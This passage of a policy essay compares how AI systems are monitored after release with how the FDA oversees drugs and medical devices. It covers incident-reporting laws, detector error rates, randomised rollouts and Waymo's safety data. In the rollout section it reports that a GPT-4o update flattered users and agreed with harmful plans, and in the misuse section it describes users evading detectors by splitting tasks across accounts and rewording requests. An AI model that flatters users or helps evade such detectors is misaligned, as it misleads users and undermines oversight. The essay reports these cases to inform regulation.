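The obstacles to monitoring after release include users' privacy and companies' trade secrets. Monitoring can also miss uses of open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, because people who run them on their own computers leave no record with a host.

The proposals so far mostly aim to detect harm. Price (2026), in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI*, argues that hospitals and developers should also share what works. If software that predicts sepsis does badly for one group of patients and unusually well for another, a safety regulator needs the first result, but other hospitals could benefit from both. Price proposes sharing this information through the monitoring system that the FDA is already considering for medical AI, so that developers could improve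 the software and hospitals could change how they use it. Epic, the largest vendor of electronic medical records, already pools patient records for a prediction tool called Cosmos, but only hospitals that contribute data can use it. To pay for wider sharing, Price suggests that Medicare and Medicaid, the US public insurance programmes, could reimburse hospitals for using AI, provided they report their results.

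Of these proposals, Price's comes closest to real-world evidence in the FDA's sense, because it would use data from routine care to learn how well a medical product performs. The others borrow mainly from drug approval and safety monitoring. Gailmard and colleagues use the phrase "real-world evidence" only in its everyday sense. Stein and colleagues hope to establish AI's causal effects, for instance by comparing regions' economic outcomes with their AI use. They do not say how analysts would deal with confounding, although the regions differ in many ways besides AI use.

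### What would count as a label change

Suppose incident reports and usage data showed that a general-purpose chatbot often gave wrong medicine doses for children. The mildest response would be to revise its system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, test results and known risks. The Ada Lovelace Institute's proposal would require such documents to also cover the period after release. The developer could also display a warning whenever someone asked about a child's dose. A stronger step would be to narrow the permitted uses, by forbidding other companies to build dosing tools for children on the model or by training it to decline questions about children's doses. The last resort would be to withdraw the model.

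A system card has much less force than a drug label. AI developers generally write their own system cards without needing a regulator's approval, and most users probably never read them.

An AI developer can control how its product is used in a way that a drug company cannot. Doctors could still prescribe denosumab to dialysis patients after the boxed warning, but a developer that runs a model on its own servers can block a use for every customer at once. It loses that control if it publishes the model's weights, because people can keep their copies.

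### Changes approved in advance

AI products also change much more often than drugs. Price describes an FDA procedure designed for this in medical AI, the predetermined change control plan. Normally, a manufacturer that significantly changes its software has to apply again, typically by showing that the new version is substantially equivalent to a product already on the market. Since each product need only resemble the one before, small differences can add up over a series of products. In one case Price cites, software for finding breast abnormalities on MRI scans served as the comparison for software that looked for brain abnormalities on CT scans.

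In a change control plan, which is part of the original application, the manufacturer tells the FDA which changes it expects to make, how it will make them and how it will test their effects. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. For example, the maker of software that helps clinicians assess skin lesions could add support for new smartphone cameras if they met the plan's specifications and passed its tests. It could not use the plan to start selling the software directly to patients, because that would be a different use. According to Price, the FDA has not yet authorised any medical AI that changes its own parameters automatically.

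These plans partly answer Carpenter and Ezell's question about when a modified model becomes a new product, because the company and the regulator settle it beforehand. But they require the company to know what will change. The developer of a general-purpose model could plan for a cheaper version or support for another language, but not for its next major model, which might have abilities nobody had predicted. A regulator could therefore approve routine updates in advance and still require full testing of each major model.

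### A model with no indication

A general-purpose model has no equivalent of the indication for which the FDA approves a drug. People use the same chatbot to write software and to ask about chest pain, and its doing one well is little evidence that it does the other well. The AI Now Institute therefore thinks FDA-style review fits specific applications best. Testers of an underlying model cannot list every use in advance, let alone every harm. Microsoft draws a similar lesson from genome editing and nanoscience, where experts found risks easier to assess once someone had applied the technology to a particular purpose.

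Regulators can avoid much of the problem by regulating uses. A hospital that buys software to read scans has a definite purpose, as does an employer that buys software to rank job applicants, so a regulator can ask whether the software serves that purpose and whom it harms. This approach works less well when someone opens a chatbot and describes their symptoms. As Price notes, general-purpose models already produce output much like that of regulated medical devices.

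Usage data could help here, as Medicare records did with denosumab in dialysis patients. If a regulator learned that millions of people were asking a chatbot about medicines, it could require evidence on that use, whether or not the developer had advertised it.

Some dangers do not depend on the use for which a model is approved. A model offered as a writing assistant may also be able to help someone carry out a cyberattack, so regulators have to assess such abilities in the model itself. The AI Now Institute suggests that financial regulation, with its attention to risks that spread through a whole system, may be a better guide than the FDA for regulating models themselves. The Ada Lovelace Institute would require approval both for the model and for its high-risk uses.

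### What the law requires now

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, June 2025) recommended adverse event reporting for AI. Gailmard and Spence also worked on the report, so it is not independent support for their proposal. California passed its frontier AI law, SB 53, three months later, and New York followed with the RAISE Act. The table compares these laws with the European and federal rules.

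| Rules | Start date | What companies do | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days | State Office of Emergency Services |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | State Department of Financial Services |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | December 2027 or August 2028 | Monitor performance throughout the system's life and report serious incidents, usually within 15 days | National market surveillance authorities |
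| US federal framework | June 2026 | Voluntarily give access to top models up to 30 days before release | Federal government |

The two state laws resemble the compulsory part of Gailmard and colleagues' design. SB 53 covers rare and extreme events, such as a death caused by a developer losing control of a model, but not wrong advice about a child's medicine. The emergency office will publish anonymised summaries, but it cannot order a model off the market. SB 53 also requires developers to publish a report on each new or substantially modified frontier model, stating its intended uses and any general restrictions. The report is similar to a drug label, except that the developer does not have to revise it when new evidence about the model emerges.

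The EU's rules are closer to drug regulation. They require companies to collect evidence on how a high-risk system performs, and they let authorities order companies to correct or withdraw it. The rules apply mainly to particular uses, such as hiring, which avoids much of the difficulty about indications. But an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

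The US federal framework focuses on the period before release. The executive order behind it states that it creates no licensing requirement. But on 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October 2026, Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, described the result as a "de facto" licensing system.

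Even so, it lacks part of what makes the FDA's veto useful. Drug companies know what kind of trial the FDA expects, and much of the resulting evidence becomes public. According to The Information, the administration was still refusing in early November 2026 to release information about its AI testing framework. Such a veto gives developers a reason to satisfy officials, but much less reason to produce evidence that anyone else can check.

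These rules are also mostly about harm. Benamouzig and Carpenter (2025), in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, describe drug regulation as an effort to learn about benefits and risks and weigh them. The EU will require high-risk systems to be suitably accurate, but none of these rules requires developers to show that their products leave people better off. Without that evidence, a regulator deciding whether to withdraw the chatbot that got children's doses wrong could count the errors, but it would not know how much good advice parents would lose.

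## What data from deployed AI systems can and cannot show

Rare chatbot errors are difficult to count. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 1 of every 100,000 conversations. If its developer runs 10,000 test conversations before release, the chance of seeing no dangerous advice is 0.99999 to the power of 10,000, or about 90%. By the rule of three, the developer would need about 300,000 test conversations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. If people have 100 million conversations a day with the chatbot after release, about 1,000 of them will contain dangerous advice.

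### Finding 1,000 cases in 100 million conversations

Suppose an AI system has 100 million conversations a day, of which 1,000 are dangerous. No team can read that many conversations, so the developer needs software to pick out the suspicious ones. If the software catches 90% of the dangerous conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, each day it will flag 900 dangerous conversations and about 100,000 harmless ones, so more than 99% of its flags will be false alarms.

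The developer can still use the flags to estimate how common the problem is. If reviewers read 1,000 flagged conversations chosen at random, they should find about nine real cases. They could then estimate that the day's flags contain between 400 and 1,700 real cases in total.

The 100 cases that the detector misses are much harder to study. They make up about one in a million of the conversations it did not flag, so reviewers would almost never find one by reading a random sample. For the same reason, reviewers can't use ordinary traffic to check that the detector catches 90% of cases. They can test it on examples they already have, but those cover only the kinds of harm that somebody has thought of.

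Running a second detector on the flagged conversations would help if the two made unrelated mistakes. A second detector with the same error rates would then leave 810 real cases and about 100 false alarms. But detectors often misclassify the same conversations. If the second detector repeated just 10% of the first one's false alarms, reviewers would have to read 10,000 harmless conversations along with the 810 real cases.

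### Harms that happen after the conversation

Hospital and insurance records often show what happened to a patient after a prescription, but a chat log stops when the user stops typing. If a chatbot wrongly reassures someone with chest pain, the log may end with a thank-you and no record of whether the person was harmed.

*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised study of 1,298 members of the public using three AI models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+). The models identified the relevant medical condition in 94.9% of scenarios when they received the written case directly. When people had to describe the problem to a model themselves and then decide what was wrong, they named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time, no better than a control group without AI. These models are much older than the ones people use now,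 so the size of the gap may have changed.

*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) splits that gap into parts. Accuracy fell from 95% on questions written by doctors to 83% on questions written by patients, and to 64% when the patient and the model exchanged several messages. A developer could discover these 31 points of the gap from its logs, because they concern what people type and how the model replies. The other 30 points are the difference between what the models said and what people concluded. To measure that part, researchers have to find out what users decided, for example in an experiment.

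Raman and colleagues warn that the split they found in this one study may not hold elsewhere. The size of each step can also depend on the order in which analysts take the steps. But the study does show that a developer with a complete record of its system's conversations could still miss half the problem.

Logs can also make a system look more harmful than it is. Sivanathan and colleagues describe a study of an AI adviser in sixteen Kenyan clinics, where 7.8% of patient visits involved a harmful recommendation. Clinicians at least partly followed the advice in 59% of those cases, but follow-up found that it harmed no patients. The AI's messages alone would have shown the harmful advice but not how the patients fared.

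Developers face the same limit when they study their own logs. Anthropic's Clio tool uses an AI model to summarise conversations and group similar ones, so analysts can see patterns without reading individual chats. In *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025), the company used Clio on about 4.5 million conversations and classed 2.9% as emotional support, advice or companionship. People tended to write more positively by the end of these conversations, but Anthropic could not tell whether they felt better the next day.

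Linking conversations to health records could answer such questions, but the records usually belong to other organisations. In *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026), Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, identify both privacy and this separation of data as obstacles. They also doubt that complaints and reports of serious incidents are enough for monitoring general-purpose AI in health.

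### What reports about medical AI leave out

Medical AI is a good test of that doubt because the FDA already collects reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions for all medical devices. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined the reports on AI devices. Its final dataset covered 823 of the about 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024, and included 943 reports from 2010 to 2023.

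Two products, a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor, account for 594 of the 943 reports. As with drugs, the number of reports does not show which products are worse, and these two makers may be more careful about reporting. No report includes the location of the event, and 32% lack a date, compared with about 22% of reports on medical devices generally. The two reports classed as deaths both concern users of the glucose monitor, but the caller did not blame the device in either case.

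Better forms would not catch every error. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that estimates an 80% chance of a disease for each of 100 patients, when only 30 of them have it. No single patient or doctor could know the estimates were wrong, because a healthy patient might just be one of the expected 20%. Detecting the error requires comparing many predictions with the eventual diagnoses.

Few companies seem to have prepared to do this. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found post-release surveillance plans for only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA. Monitoring is difficult partly because hospitals often learn the correct diagnosis late or never. A tool can also get worse without anyone changing it, because the hospital buys a new scanner or starts treating different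 patients.

Evidence from before release is often limited too. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* found registered trials for only 34 of the devices. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that companies had recalled 7.8% of devices that lacked a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those that had one. This comparison is observational, and the devices differed in other ways. After adjusting for those differences, the researchers estimated that a typical device had a one-year recall risk of 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, with wide margins of error.

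### Who used which model, and for what

Even developers may not know how many people use a model, and outsiders usually have less information. Developers can count accounts and conversations, but one person may have several accounts, and a company that builds a product on the model may send thousands of people's questions through a single account.

User ratings are a poor substitute for a full count of errors because most people don't leave any. At one academic hospital, staff had 74,729 interactions with a chatbot built into the medical records system and rated only 1,196 of them, or 1.6%. Unell, Fuentes and colleagues (2026) report in *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* that trainee doctors used the chatbot often but seldom rated it, while nurses were much more likely to. An average rating would therefore reflect the nurses' experience more than the trainees'. A thumbs-down may also mean that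 the answer was correct but in the wrong format.

People choose which model to use, so comparisons between models can be confounded. If people with complicated illnesses tend to pay for the stronger model, its conversations may contain more medical errors even if it would answer any given question better. Researchers could try to emulate a target trial, but they would need to adjust for users' health and education, which chat logs rarely record.

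By the time researchers have enough data, the model may also have changed. The study of denosumab in dialysis patients could combine people who started the drug in 2013 with people who started it in 2020, because the drug was the same. Ren and colleagues found that the median time from authorisation to recall was 458 days for recalled AI devices. A chatbot developer may replace its model several times in that period, and can change the model's instructions or tools even more often.

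The ways people use an AI system also change. *From More to Better* (Chou, Schultzberg and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that a company tests for two weeks, mostly on routine debugging. After release, people start using it to move whole programs to new systems. If the test included a few such jobs, analysts could give them more weight, but if it included none, more data on debugging would not help.

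Some users try to cause harm without being noticed, a problem with no real equivalent in the study of drug side effects. A criminal can divide a task among several accounts so that each conversation looks innocent, or keep rewording requests until a detector stops flagging them. A detector with a 90% success rate on old cases may therefore do much worse on new ones. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes methods for anticipating misuse as immature and notes that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

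Detailed logs can help with this problem. Anthropic has described how Clio revealed a network of accounts using similar prompts to produce spam for search engines. The pattern across accounts looked like a violation even though the individual conversations did not.

Only the developer could have found that network, because only the developer had the logs. Outside researchers cannot check such a finding or look for patterns the company would prefer not to publish. Developers could run a regulator's analyses on their own logs, as the FDA's partners do in Sentinel, without handing over anyone's conversations. The regulator would still need a way to check that the logs were complete.

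### Randomised rollouts

AI developers can run randomised trials on their ordinary users, which gives them a big advantage over drug regulators. A developer gives a new version to a randomly chosen group and compares the results with those of a group that keeps the old one. Random assignment removes confounding. Developers can also run the new version on live questions without showing anyone its answers, and compare those answers with the ones users receive. Chou and colleagues, who include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, recommend both methods.

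Rare harms are hard to detect even at this scale. Suppose the developer of the chatbot in the first example gives a new version to 10% of its users and compares them with another 10% who keep the old version. Each group has 10 million conversations a day. If the new version doubles the rate of dangerous advice, from about 100 cases a day to about 200, a developer that could count every case would notice within a day.

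With the imperfect detector, however, the developer would see about 10,180 flags in one group and 10,090 in the other. Chance alone often produces a difference that large, so the developer would need about 20 days of data for an 80% chance of detecting the doubling. The new version's writing style might also set off the detector slightly more often. A rise in the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.101% would add 100 flags a day, more than the 90 that the doubling of real harm adds.

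A fair comparison can also measure the wrong outcome. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users and agreed with them even when they were wrong or describing harmful plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had done well in the company's standard tests, and people who tried it in a small comparison with the old version seemed to like it. OpenAI released it even though some expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off. The company had no specific test for sycophancy.

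People often like flattery, so asking users whether they preferred the new version could not reveal that its flattery was a fault. A larger trial would have given OpenAI a more precise measurement of the same misleading outcome. Data from use may also have been part of the cause, because the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training signals.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it on 28 April, after users had shared examples of its behaviour online. The withdrawal took about a day, compared with more than two years for Makena. Fast withdrawal limits how many people a bad update can affect, but only after somebody notices the problem. That might take months if a chatbot gives slightly worse medical advice to a small group of patients, which is harder to notice than flattery of every user.

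### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Harm is easier to measure when the outcome is visible and someone has to report it. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, must report its crashes to the US federal road safety regulator. Through June 2026, its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. In its own analysis, Waymo found 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. For crashes with serious injuries or deaths, the reduction was 95%.

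Waymo did not assign journeys at random, so the result depends on how it built the comparison group. It used police crash records and mileage estimates for ordinary passenger vehicles in the areas where it operates, excluding freeways. It gave more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most, because busy city centres have more crashes per mile. It then adjusted the human injury rate upward to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police.

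The last adjustment favours Waymo, and the true share of unreported crashes may differ between cities. Even without it, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction about 74%. Waymo could not adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. Its comparison group also includes drunk drivers and people in old cars. The analysis therefore supports the claim that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than current traffic on the same kinds of streets, but it does not show that they are safer than a sober, attentive person in a new car.

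Confounding would have to be very strong to explain a difference of more than fivefold. Waymo has a stake in this result, but it has published its methods in peer-reviewed journals, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. Outside researchers can check much less about any chatbot.

The figures don't cover freeways, however. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Three of them had entered a stretch of Highway 101 that was closed for construction, and another appeared to try to get past police who were slowing traffic, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Waymo had already taken corrective action after similar incidents in May. The ban will last until the company shows the department that it has fixed the problem.

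California's ban on Waymo's freeway driving resembles a change to a drug's label, since it removes one use and leaves the others. Waymo's injury statistics would not have prompted it. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports the company's statement that the construction-zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions. The department acted on near misses, which made sense because workers were in the construction zones and the earlier fix had not worked.

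### Harms too severe to wait for

Regulators can learn from near misses only if they occur before serious harm and someone notices them. There may be no such warning before the worst harms that AI might cause, such as helping someone carry out an attack that kills thousands of people. The boxed warning on the drug denosumab followed a study that counted hundreds of cases of dangerously low calcium, but it would be unacceptable to wait for hundreds of mass attacks to get a reliable estimate of the risk from AI.

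A clean record also gives little reassurance. By the rule of three, a year without a catastrophe is compatible with a true rate of up to three a year. Having more users does not lower that limit. Ten times as many safe conversations make the highest plausible risk per conversation ten times lower, but there are also ten times as many conversations, so the upper limit per year stays the same. Each new model also makes the old record less relevant, especially if the new model has abilities earlier ones lacked.

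Withdrawing a model quickly does not help much if the harm is irreversible. A developer can shut down a model within hours of an attack, but it cannot undo the attack or recall copies that people have downloaded or stolen.

The developer therefore has to look for these dangers before release, by testing whether a model can help with an attack and whether its safeguards withstand attempts to get around them. Testers can try to cause a rare event, whereas the 10,000 conversations in the first example would include one only by chance. But the tests can't show how many people will attempt an attack after release, or whether any of them will find a method the testers missed.
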